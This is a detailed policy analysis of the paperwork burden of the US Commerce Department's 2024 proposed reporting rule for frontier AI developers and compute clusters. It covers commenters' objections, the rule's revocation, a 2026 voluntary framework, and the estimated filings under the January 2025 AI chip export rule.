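The proposal was unclear about how much a company would have to write each quarter. In the preamble, BIS said that companies that had answered the January survey would report only additions and changes, and that a company with no changes could send a simple notice. The regulation itself had no such limit, and said that a company notifying BIS of a covered activity "will receive questions" and must answer all of them.

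Requiring companies to answer in full every quarter, instead of once with updates afterward, could more than double the burden. If each quarterly notice takes 4 hours, a full set of answers 200 and an update 35, a company that answers in full once and then sends three updates spends 321 hours a year. Fifteen such companies spend 4,815 hours, close to BIS's estimate of 5,000. If each has to answer in full every quarter, it spends 816 hours a year, for a total of 12,240.

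Cluster owners could not be sure what they would have to report. The regulation listed four subjects that BIS's questions must cover: training activities, model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. It did not list the location and computing power of a cluster, which Biden had specifically told Commerce to collect, though BIS could add questions of its own. A cloud company that owned a qualifying cluster and a developer that rented it for a training run might both have had to report the same project.

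Companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties, as the law firm Hinckley Allen notes in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. A company facing that risk would probably have lawyers review each answer before submitting it, and their time counts as burden too.

### What BIS published about the costs

BIS presented its required analysis in about one page of the Federal Register, under four numbered points. In the first, a single sentence, it classified the proposal as a significant regulatory action under Executive Order 12866. The second dealt with paperwork. In the third, BIS stated that the proposal had no implications for the division of power between states and the federal government. The fourth was the small-business certification.

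BIS estimated the paperwork burden at "5,000 hours per year aggregated across all new respondents". It planned to use its umbrella clearance, number 0694-0119, with no change to the approved burden or cost. BIS did not state how many respondents it assumed, how many responses it expected from each, or how long each response would take.

The proposal gives the number of companies only in its small-business discussion. BIS assessed that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds at the time of publication, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. It reasoned that small entities do not typically have access to the vast computing power needed for training at this scale. On this basis, Commerce's chief counsel for regulation certified to the Small Business Administration that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small entities.

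BIS cited one source for its claim that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", an April 2024 article by Rahman, Owen and You of the research group Epoch AI, *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*. A list of existing models is reasonable evidence about the past, but BIS was proposing to collect companies' plans for the next six months. The article was also five months old when the proposal appeared, and its list is little help in counting clusters.

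The certification was probably still right. Its weak point is that federal size standards for this industry are based on revenue, and a start-up can raise a lot of money before it has any revenue. On H100 chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $174 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. A company with 50 employees, no sales and a few hundred million dollars from investors could pay for such a run and still count as a small business. But one or two such companies would hardly be a "substantial number", and a burden of a few hundred hours would be minor for a company spending $174 million on one training run.

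BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow as the technology advanced. It added that Commerce would update the thresholds, which might limit the growth, but it forecast neither the growth nor the new thresholds. The number of companies above the thresholds at publication is a poor guide to how many would have to report in later years.

### Hours per company

Dividing the total by 15 companies, the upper end of BIS's range, gives about 333 hours per company per year, or 83 per quarter. That is roughly two months of full-time work for one person each year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) also read the estimate as covering 15 companies. If fewer companies reported, each one's share would be larger. The table values each hour at $51.18, the wage BIS used for its industry surveys at the time.

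| Companies reporting | Hours per company per year | Hours per company per quarter | Yearly cost per company at $51.18 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 | $17,060 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 | $25,590 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 | $51,180 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 | $255,900 |

BIS's single estimate of 5,000 hours contradicts the lower end of its range for the number of companies. If no company exceeds the thresholds, nobody files a report and the burden is zero. If BIS had applied that range at a fixed 333 hours per company, its estimate would have run from zero to 5,000 hours.

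The two figures can be reconciled in a few ways. BIS may have calculated the total for the largest number of companies it thought possible. If 15 companies each send four reports and each report takes 80 hours, or two working weeks, the total is 4,800 hours, which rounds to 5,000. Alternatively, the two figures may describe different groups. The count covers companies already over the thresholds, but the duty to report also applies to companies planning to cross them within six months, so BIS could expect reports even if the count was zero on publication day. The January survey supports this explanation, because BIS had already found companies it considered to be developing or planning such models.

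The word "new" in "all new respondents" is also ambiguous. It may mean everyone the proposal would add to the umbrella clearance, or only companies that had not answered the January survey. On the second reading, the total would leave out the continuing reports of companies that had answered. If ten of 15 companies had already answered, for example, the 5,000 hours would cover only the other five, at 1,000 hours each. The first reading seems more natural, since BIS went on to describe the hours as an increase in the clearance's burden, but BIS did not specify in the notice which it meant.

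### The umbrella clearance

BIS described how the clearance works in a 2022 supporting statement, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, which was the current version when the proposal came out. BIS expected about 28,000 companies to fill in a survey each year, taking 8 to 14 hours each and 11 on average, which gives the approved total of 308,000 hours.

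The AI reports would have added 1.6 percent to that total, as much as about 455 average surveys. But each quarterly AI report would have taken a respondent 83 hours, more than seven times as long as the average survey, and a year of reports would have taken about 30 times as long. Adding all the AI reports to BIS's figures would have raised the average time per response only from 11 hours to about 11.2.

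The gap in hours is plausible, because AI developers would have had to explain in prose how they guard their model weights and what their red teams found. BIS's usual survey is an Excel form with drop-down menus and check-boxes, and BIS first sends a draft to companies and outside experts to test. The survey asks mostly for management information that companies already keep, such as employment, finances and suppliers. It has few open-ended questions, which BIS regards as the most time-consuming kind.

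The two collections also differed in purpose and timing. BIS runs its surveys occasionally, at the request of other agencies, mainly in defence. It usually collects three past years of data and one projected year, and tends to finish the report within 12 to 18 months. AI developers would have reported every quarter, with no end date. BIS justified the umbrella clearance partly by saying that it often sends out similar questionnaires that differ mainly in the industry they cover. The AI reports fit that description poorly, though BIS does add a few non-standard questions to some surveys and had the same legal power, section 705 of the DPA, for both collections.

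BIS's claim that the clearance had room for another 5,000 hours is easier to accept. The total seems to have been a generous upper limit that the bureau rarely revisited. A Department of Commerce (2016) notice had already put the total at 308,000 hours and 28,000 respondents. In its 2019 supporting statement, BIS wrote that it had raised the number of respondents and lowered the hours in light of recent experience, yet both figures were the same as in 2016. That sentence may have been left over from an older version.

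The completed surveys suggest that actual use was well below the ceiling of 28,000 companies a year. When the Bureau of Industry and Security sought renewal in 2025, it listed five surveys since the previous extension. Four covered pharmaceutical ingredients, influenza vaccines, older types of chip and microelectronics. The fifth, a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", was probably the survey of January 2024. Reaching the ceiling would have required 84,000 responses over three years. The AI survey can have supplied only a handful, so the other four would have had to average about 21,000 companies each, and the United States is very unlikely to have that many companies involved in making influenza vaccine.

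None of the five surveys changed the estimates. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) asked OIRA to renew the clearance with the same figures: 28,000 respondents, an average of 11 hours each, and 308,000 hours in total. The published average would not have shown anything BIS had learned from AI companies about how long their answers took.

Using the umbrella clearance also made the estimate hard for outsiders to check. BIS planned to send each company questions after receiving its notice, so commenters had no form to test against the 5,000 hours. BIS invited comments on every part of the proposal, particularly the quarterly schedule, data storage and the thresholds. The schedule affects the burden, but BIS did not specifically ask whether its total was right. Renewals of the clearance brought little outside scrutiny either, since BIS received no comments on it in 2019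 or 2022 and one irrelevant comment in 2025.

A separate information request for the AI reports would have taken longer, because BIS would have had to show its calculation, describe the questions and take comments on both. But the proposal was already open for comment for 30 days, so BIS could have published a draft questionnaire with it with little delay.

### Pricing the hours

BIS gave no dollar figure in the proposal, but one can be calculated using its method for the umbrella clearance. That method assumes that an hour of a respondent's time costs about the same as an hour of the federal employee working on the survey, and uses the salary for GS-13, step 1, a mid-career professional grade. The 5,000 hours come to $181,200 at the 2019 rate of $36.24, $255,900 at the 2022 rate of $51.18, and $288,900 at the 2025 rate of $57.78. BIS calculated the 2019 rate from a base salary of $75,628,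 whereas the 2022 rate matches pay for the same grade with the supplement for staff in the Washington area, and this difference accounts for most of the increase between those years.

In the 2022 statement, BIS then reduced its dollar estimate by assuming that only 75 percent of companies would respond, even though the surveys are mandatory. This lowered the estimate from 308,000 hours to 231,000, at a cost of $11.8 million. The same discount would lower the estimated cost of the AI reports to about $192,000. But it would make little sense there, because BIS could easily follow up with 15 well-known companies, and they would risk penalties if they didn't report.

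The federal salary is also too low for this work, because it leaves out benefits and office costs and because the people who can describe a laboratory's security or its weapons-related tests are senior engineers, researchers and lawyers. At an assumed $250 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1.25 million a year, or about $83,000 for each of 15 companies. BIS's method for the clearance also leaves out expenses other than staff time, such as the outside counsel or secure system for handling the answers that the AI reports might require.

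The proposal did not estimate the government's own costs. BIS budgeted four full-time employees for all the surveys under the clearance. Fifteen companies filing every quarter would send up to 60 sets of answers a year. Staff would have to check each one for gaps and follow up on unclear points, and they would need to understand AI development well enough to know what was missing.

At any reasonable wage, the paperwork would cost far less than $200 million a year, the threshold for an economically significant rule in September 2024. The 5,000 hours would have to cost $40,000 each to reach it. Even if BIS had underestimated the time a hundredfold, 500,000 hours at $250 each would cost $125 million.

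### Why the proposal had no full cost-benefit analysis

The national security exemptions do not explain the missing analysis. BIS classed the proposal as significant under Executive Order 12866, although it could have argued that the proposal concerned a military function and so fell outside the order. The DPA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not affect whether that order applies. BIS did not mention the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, but the paperwork cost was so far below that law's threshold that BIS did not need its security exclusion.

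The proposal's classification explains why BIS published no impact analysis. BIS called the proposal "significant" without saying whether it was economically significant, the class that requires a full analysis. BIS's own figures imply a paperwork cost of well under $1 million, so the proposal most likely counted as significant because it raised new legal or policy issues, as a standing duty to report on unfinished AI models plainly did. If BIS wrote the short assessment that such a rule requires, it did not print it in the notice.

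Whether that was the right class depends on effects other than paperwork. The other costs look modest, because a company could send its notice and start training the same day, without waiting for permission.

The proposal's largest potential cost was probably a leak of the reported information. BIS would have held the training plans and security arrangements of the leading American developers in one place, and it called this information "extremely sensitive". The DPA makes such submissions confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, but hackers could still steal them. If a theft would cost the companies $10 billion, a 2 percent chance of one each year would be an expected loss of $200 million a year, enough on its own to reach the threshold. The $10 billion and 2 percent figures are illustrations, and 2 percent may well be too high. BIS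 asked for advice on how to store the data but published no estimate of the risk.

Benefits also count toward the threshold, and BIS claimed large ones without quantifying them. It wrote that the defence industry must be able to use these models, and that the government needed to know which were reliable, which were secure against attack, and which could help an adversary build weapons. All of these benefits depend on later decisions. For example, a report that a model can help design a pathogen protects nobody until an official or the developer acts on it, and BIS could fairly say that it could not predict those actions.

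The break-even method in Circular A-4 is meant for such cases. At a cost of $1.25 million a year, the reports would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by about one in 80,000. If they lowered it by one in 500, the yearly benefit would be $200 million, and the proposal would have belonged in the class of rules with the largest economic effects, which require a full analysis. For a reduction between those two, the benefits would have exceeded the paperwork cost, but BIS would still not have had to do a full analysis.

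## Objections to the reporting proposal and what became of it

Three trade associations told BIS that 5,000 hours was too low, but none offered its own figure. The leading AI developers that commented accepted mandatory reporting and mostly asked for fewer reports and more time. Several AI safety groups wanted BIS to collect much more information. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule, mainly because it thought the agency was misusing the Defense Production Act. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal three months later, before BIS had issued a final rule.

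### Disputes over the 5,000 hours

The trade association CCIA wrote that BIS's estimate, an average of 333 hours per company, "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, said its members' experience also suggested the estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reached the same conclusion after asking its members. It said a company would need time to coordinate the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, along with the lawyers who support each team.

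A rough calculation from that list shows that the dispute is about whether a report takes each person one day or several. If two people from each of the five groups spend three working days on every quarterly report, that is 240 hours a quarter and 960 a year per company, or 14,400 hours a year for 15 companies, nearly three times BIS's total. If the same ten people spend one day each, the total is 4,800 hours, about what BIS estimated.

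Some companies must have known how many hours the January 2024 survey took, because they had answered it. SIIA discussed BIS's questions in enough detail to suggest that some of its members had seen them. It objected, for instance, to a focus on whether a developer would "pause" its work, and to overstating the role of outside evaluators. A company could have reported its hours, and marked the number confidential if necessary. The associations had an interest in a high estimate, so their claim would have been more convincing with a number to support it.

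The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also misread 333 hours as the most BIS expected any company to spend, when that figure is the lowest average in BIS's range.

Other commenters thought the burden was small. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called the rule "narrow, non-burdensome". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) agreed that compliance would cost little compared with training large models or running large clusters. This is hard to dispute, because even if the burden were ten times BIS's estimate, a company would spend 3,330 hours a year, or about $830,000 at $250 an hour. That is roughly half a percent of the $174 million a training run at the threshold might cost.

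But the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an estimate of the time itself, and a company's ability to pay doesn't make that estimate accurate. Money may also be the wrong measure of the strain on a company, because the people best able to describe a model's dangerous capabilities are the ones testing for them, and the company can't quickly hire more.

### How often to report

CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year rather than every quarter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for one a year. Anthropic wanted two a year and more time to answer questions, according to Bullock's (2024) analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. CCIA suggested allowing 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions, and warned that BIS would itself struggle to review so much material every quarter.

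How much time a slower schedule would save depends on what later reports contain. Assume, as before, that a notice takes 4 hours, a full set of answers 200 and an update 35. One company's yearly hours are then:

| Schedule | Full answers once, then updates | Full answers every time |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 321 | 816 |
| Twice a year | 243 | 408 |
| Once a year | 204 | 204 |

Moving from quarterly to annual reports saves 117 hours if later reports contain only changes, and somewhat less in practice, because each annual report would have more changes to describe. Keeping quarterly reports but limiting them to changes saves 495 hours. CCIA also asked for a version of this, in which a company with nothing new could confirm that a reported model or cluster was still operating. BIS had already promised something similar in the preamble, so it could have met much of the objection by writing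 that promise into the regulation.

The case for quarterly notices is that large projects can start and finish quickly. Each notice covered the next six months, so annual notices would have left half of each year's plans unreported unless BIS also lengthened that period. Twice-yearly notices would have covered plans for the whole year, but they would have missed any run that a company decided on after filing one notice and completed before the next. A qualifying run could take about a month on a cluster at the reporting threshold.

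Quarterly notices leave the same gap, but a shorter one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024) thought the schedule generally appropriate but worried that a developer might start a risky run just after filing. It wanted companies to notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they unexpectedly decided on a qualifying run. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also wanted BIS to be able to request reports between the quarterly dates. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major capability gains with imminent consequences for national defence.

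Encode Justice, a youth organisation, cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that the team concluded after the release that the model was unsafe. Under the proposed reporting schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months. The group wanted BIS to be free to ask questions in the two weeks before a model's release and within two weeks before or after a large training run.

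An annual report combined with a prompt notice of each new run would have given BIS earlier warning than the quarterly schedule and taken companies less time. In the example above, a company that started three unexpected runs in a year would spend 216 hours instead of 321. But BIS would have had to define the triggering events tightly. A company can easily tell when it has decided to train a model above 10^26 operations, but its lawyers could need the whole five days to decide whether a model has unexpectedly become more dangerous.

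### What BIS could ask

The regulation listed four topics but let BIS ask about others. Bullock reports that OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. SIIA warned that broad questions could produce more data than BIS could use. CCIA wanted BIS to write the questionnaire through an open consultation. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but asked for a clearer description of the information required.

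The open list can reasonably be defended, because methods for testing AI models were changing fast in 2024 and a questionnaire fixed by regulation would have gone out of date. Encode Justice saw BIS's freedom to change its questions as a strength, and SIIA itself expected the standard performance tests to change over time. SIIA also wanted room for explanatory answers on some subjects, although these take longer to write. BIS could have kept the freedom to change its questions by publishing the questionnaire and revising it once a year.

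The safety groups' requests show how much the burden could have grown under the open-ended wording. MIRI proposed about 30 further requests, several with many parts. They covered each cluster's chips and electricity contracts, the identity of large customers, emergency shutdown procedures, internal forecasts of AI progress, and employees who had recently left with knowledge of secret methods. If each request took ten hours to answer, the first set of answers would take about 300 hours, nearly the yearly average BIS estimated.

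Others proposed additional requirements. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for the raw data from red-team tests and anonymous profiles of the testers. He argued that average results can hide rare dangerous answers and that testers without expertise in biology may miss biological risks. He also proposed a national registry of large collections of chips that would list each processor. Palisade Research asked for quarterly interviews with employees and a summary that non-experts could read.

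METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) was more restrained. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, called the requirements "thoughtfully limited in scope" and suggested specific tests whose results BIS could request, including trials comparing how well people plan biological attacks with and without an AI model's help. Such trials are expensive, but METR's proposed wording covered tests a company had already conducted, so the added burden would mostly have been writing them up. METR also pointed out a drafting error. BIS wanted companies to report steps to "improve performance" on red-team tests, but a model that performs better on a test of whether it can help build a weapon is more dangerous.

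Companies and safety groups largely agreed on storage. The proposal had companies send notices by ordinary email. SIIA pointed out that if a company sends an encrypted file and then its password to the same inbox, anyone who breaks into that inbox gets both. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. The trade associations also wanted a clear exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

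### Individuals and open-source projects

The definition of who had to report included individuals, but almost none could have afforded a qualifying cluster or training run.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that open-source projects would have difficulty answering questions about the "ownership and possession" of model weights, because they can have many informal contributors in several countries and no clear owner. It also feared that the paperwork would discourage people from contributing. Mozilla (2024) suggested that BIS work with the Open Source Initiative on a framework suited to these projects.

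Someone has to pay for the computing needed to train a model above the proposed reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. A single company, Meta, built Llama 3.1, the largest openly released model at the time, and said it used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. A volunteer who later adapted such a model would have had to report only if the adaptation itself took more than 10^26 operations. Asking who owns a model's weights does stop making sense once the developer publishes them, since thousands of people then have copies, but BIS could have accepted "published" as a complete answer.

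The Center for Data Innovation also wanted the reporting duty to depend on a model's performance, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. But BIS wanted reports on plans, before there was any performance to measure. MIRI and Encode Justice both accepted computing power as a measure that was imperfect but probably the best available.

A fixed computing threshold becomes a less accurate measure of a model's capability over time. MIRI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the performance of a September 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, and would not have to report it. MIRI therefore thought BIS might need to lower the threshold. Mozilla wanted the threshold reviewed at least every six months to keep the rule focused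 on the most advanced models, which would more likely mean raising it over time. The number of companies reporting in later years depended heavily on whether BIS raised or lowered the threshold.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allows continuing reports

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that the DPA is an emergency law, that AI is not an emergency, and that Congress never meant the law to support "ongoing and indefinite" reporting. Past practice supported the critics, since BIS had used section 705, the DPA's information-gathering power, mainly for one-off studies of particular industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994. According to Bullock, President George H. W. Bush objected in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans".

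The text of section 705 favours BIS. It lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as may be necessary or appropriate, "in his discretion", to administer the Act. Congress added that this power "includes" studies of the industrial base, so such studies are one example of its use. The section doesn't require a declared emergency or limit the government to a single survey. Bullock concluded that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy but would find it much harder to show that it was unlawful.

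Some of his supporting examples are weaker. He notes that presidents have used the DPA to keep natural gas flowing to California and to block Chinese purchases of American chip companies. Those actions relied on the Act's separate provisions on priority orders and foreign investment, so they show that the Act applies beyond weapons factories but not how much information section 705 allows the government to demand.

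A legal challenge would have been stronger if it had attacked the link between particular questions and the DPA. BIS had a good argument for asking which models the defence industry could rely on. Under Secretary Alan Estevez, quoted in Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, presented the rule as a continuation of BIS's long practice of surveying that industry. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn, says the reports would also give the government advance notice of activities it might want to keep from China through export restrictions. Export controls rest on a different statute, so a company could have argued that BIS was using the DPA to gather information for another purpose. That case would still have been hard to win, because the section and the Act's definition of "national defense" are broadly worded.

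No court considered the question. A challenge would probably have had to come from a company with a duty to report, and Bullock found nothing in the developers' comments that objected fundamentally to mandatory reporting. The developers were already sharing similar information voluntarily. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have settled the question.

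### How many companies would have reported

BIS's estimate that the rule would affect zero to 15 companies was defensible in September 2024. No developer had announced a model above 10^26 operations, and METR also expected the rule to affect few organisations, "if any", at first. The number of clusters covered depended on the numerical precision of the operations, which BIS had not specified.

Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing the cluster threshold of 10^20 by a chip's rating at each precision, without sparsity, gives the number of chips a cluster needs:

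| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 101,000 | 50,500 | not supported |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 |

xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis about a week before BIS published the proposal. The cluster reaches 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1 percent below the threshold, and nearly double the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. Whether the proposal covered it could therefore depend on the choice of precision.

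The proposal measured a cluster's "theoretical maximum" performance "for AI training", which suggests using the fastest arithmetic that developers can train with. In 2024 that was arguably 8-bit, since the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit. The 4-bit column becomes more relevant over time. If BIS had accepted 4-bit arithmetic as suitable for training, about 11,000 B200s would have been enough to reach the reporting threshold, a number that many second-tier cloud companies could afford.

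A model passed the proposed reporting threshold of 10^26 operations soon afterwards. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took several times that many. In *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence.

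Those forecasts count models worldwide, and one company may train several, so the number of American companies grows more slowly. By late 2026, at least five American developers had probably crossed the threshold or planned to: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave would very likely have had to report their clusters, bringing the total to at least nine. Smaller cloud companies, chip designers and well-funded start-ups might raise it to 20, especially if BIS used 8-bit arithmetic. The estimate is rough because companies rarely disclose the networking inside a cluster or their training plans for the next six months.

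At 333 hours each, nine companies would spend about 3,000 hours a year and 20 would spend about 6,700. BIS's total of 5,000 falls near the middle, so its count of companies looks more reasonable than its critics might have expected. Its assumption that every company spends the same number of hours is weaker, because a company with three large models and three clusters has more to describe than a company with one of each. If half of the 333 hours is fixed and the other half triples, the company spends about 667 hours. Fifteen such companies would spend 10,000 hours, which would still cost only $2.5 million at $250 an hour.

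### The revocation and the voluntary framework of 2026

In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course. The new administration did so on its first day, 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

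BIS never issued a final rule, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report under the proposal. The revocation did not itself withdraw the proposal, but it removed the presidential instruction that the proposal was meant to carry out. It left in place the other legal authorities BIS had cited, the DPA and Executive Order 13603, through which President Obama delegated DPA powers to Commerce in 2012. A later administration could propose similar reporting requirements on that basis, though it would need new thresholds and a new count of companies.

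The argument over hours was also left unresolved. Because BIS issued no final regulation, it did not owe commenters the written answers that the DPA requires, so it never had to explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours or say whether the January survey supported the trade associations.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice.

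The Paperwork Reduction Act covers voluntary requests as well as compulsory ones, so making the framework voluntary does not by itself remove the need for a burden estimate. But the government may not owe one if it negotiates different terms with each developer or deals with only six or seven, fewer than the Act's minimum of ten. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it has probably not published an estimate. An estimate of hours would also leave out the delay of up to a month in selling a finished model, which may be a larger burden on a developer than the paperwork.

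## The January 2025 chip export framework and its estimate of 800 extra filings

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 2025 diffusion rule, which was much broader than the reporting proposal it had not yet finished. That proposal would have covered at most 15 companies when BIS published it. The diffusion rule covered exports of advanced AI chips to every country, including foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, as most do. BIS estimated that the rule would add 800 submissions to its existing paperwork. Whether that estimate is plausible depends on who would have had to file and how often.

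### Who needed a licence

BIS set most of the rule's limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. The reporting proposal's threshold for clusters did not adjust for the number of bits, so which clusters it covered depended on the precision chosen. The diffusion rule required a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and for some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

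What a buyer had to do depended on where it was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters:

- Buyers from 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips under a new licence exception. They first had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.
- Buyers from China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo faced the same near-total ban as before.
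- Buyers from everywhere else, well over 100 countries including Poland, India and Brazil, needed a licence unless they bought very little or BIS had approved them in advance.

Most of the new paperwork would have come from the countries between the allies and the embargoed ones. Before the diffusion rule, a Polish or Brazilian company with no parent in an embargoed country could buy these chips without a licence. Under the rule, it could use an exception for small orders, up to a yearly limit. Above that limit, its supplier had to apply for a licence, which BIS would presumably approve until the country reached its cap, and refuse afterwards. The cap could double if the country's government gave the US security assurances.

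The table converts the main limits into H100s. For the small-order exception, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) cites a White House estimate of about 1,700 chips, which matches the calculation.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
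| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Faster chips use up these limits sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 750 of them would exhaust a buyer's small-order allowance. As buyers moved to newer chips, more buyers would have needed licences even if they bought no more chips.

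Data-centre operators could also apply to become "validated end users", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves in advance so that suppliers can ship to them without a licence for each sale. A company from the United States or an allied country could seek universal status, which let it build in most of the world provided it kept at least 75 percent of its computing power within the allied group and put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Other companies could seek national status, which covered one country at a time. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips shipped to approved operators did not count toward a country's cap.

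The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A developer needed a licence to export a model's unpublished weights if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. BIS exempted models that were less capable than the best model with published weights. Companies from the allied group could still store controlled weights in most countries if the data centre met the rule's security standards. BIS would normally refuse licences to everyone else.

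Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet three of its most demanding security paragraphs. BIS made the new exceptions and authorisations available immediately.

### Eight hundred submissions

BIS's rulemaking analysis has five numbered points that fill less than one page of the 41-page rule. BIS first noted that executive orders direct agencies to assess all costs and benefits, and that a 2011 order stresses quantifying both. It then classified the rule as a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866 and turned to paperwork without giving a dollar figure.

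On paperwork, BIS wrote that the rule would "increase the number of submissions by 800", and that it did not expect the increase to exceed the totals OMB had already approved. It gave no period but presumably meant per year, since those totals are annual. The other three points were standard statements, including that section 1762 of ECRA exempted the rule from notice and comment and that BIS had therefore prepared no small-business analysis.

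BIS listed four existing information collections and the average time per response for each. It did not divide the 800 submissions among them or calculate a total in hours. The last column below multiplies each average by 800, as if all the submissions used that form.

| Collection | Time per response | Time for 800 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | 29.6 minutes | 395 hours |
| Licence exception submissions | 1.5 hours | 1,200 hours |
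| Keeping records for five years | Under 1 minute | Under 14 hours |
| Export declarations | 3 minutes | 40 hours |

If the 800 extra submissions were any mix of licence applications and exception filings, they would have taken between 395 and 1,200 hours, or 8 to 24 percent of the 5,000 hours BIS had estimated for the reporting proposal. At $250 an hour, they would have cost between $99,000 and $300,000, compared with $1.25 million for the reporting proposal.

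A worldwide licensing rule therefore appears to impose a much smaller burden than a questionnaire for 15 companies. The difference comes from the time BIS allowed for each response, which was about 83 hours for an AI report and half an hour for an export licence application, rather than from the number of responses. The 15 companies, reporting quarterly, would have sent only 60 reports a year. Some difference in time is reasonable, because the application is a standard online form and the AI reports would have been long written answers.

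But 29.6 minutes is an average for the general application form, and chip exporters would have had more to do than most applicants. They had to calculate the TPP of each item, file a separate application for each country under a cap and attach a purchase order. If each application took 6.25 hours to prepare, 800 would take 5,000 hours, the same as the estimate for the reporting proposal. An exporter could easily spend 6.25 hours establishing who ultimately owns a new customer.

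The number of submissions is even harder to assess, because BIS did not explain how it reached 800. Several provisions would have added submissions. BIS generally limited licences for these chips to one year instead of the usual four, so a customer that took deliveries over four years would have needed four licences. For small orders, the exporter had to send BIS the buyer's certification within 30 days of shipping. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Buyers had to report when they reached their yearly limit.

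The small-order exception also excluded sales through distributors. Suppose a university in Warsaw wants one server with eight H100s and orders it from a Polish reseller. The order is tiny, but the reseller can't use the exception and will probably need a licence to hand over the server. Eight hundred submissions spread over more than 100 countries would allow fewer than eight such sales per country, with nothing left for larger buyers. (Gaming cards were not a problem, because a separate exception covered chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres.)

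BIS said alongside the 1.5-hour figure that companies are "rarely required" to make submissions for licence exceptions. That may have been true of its older exceptions, but the new exceptions for allies and small orders both required submissions in some circumstances. The remark was probably standard wording that nobody revised.

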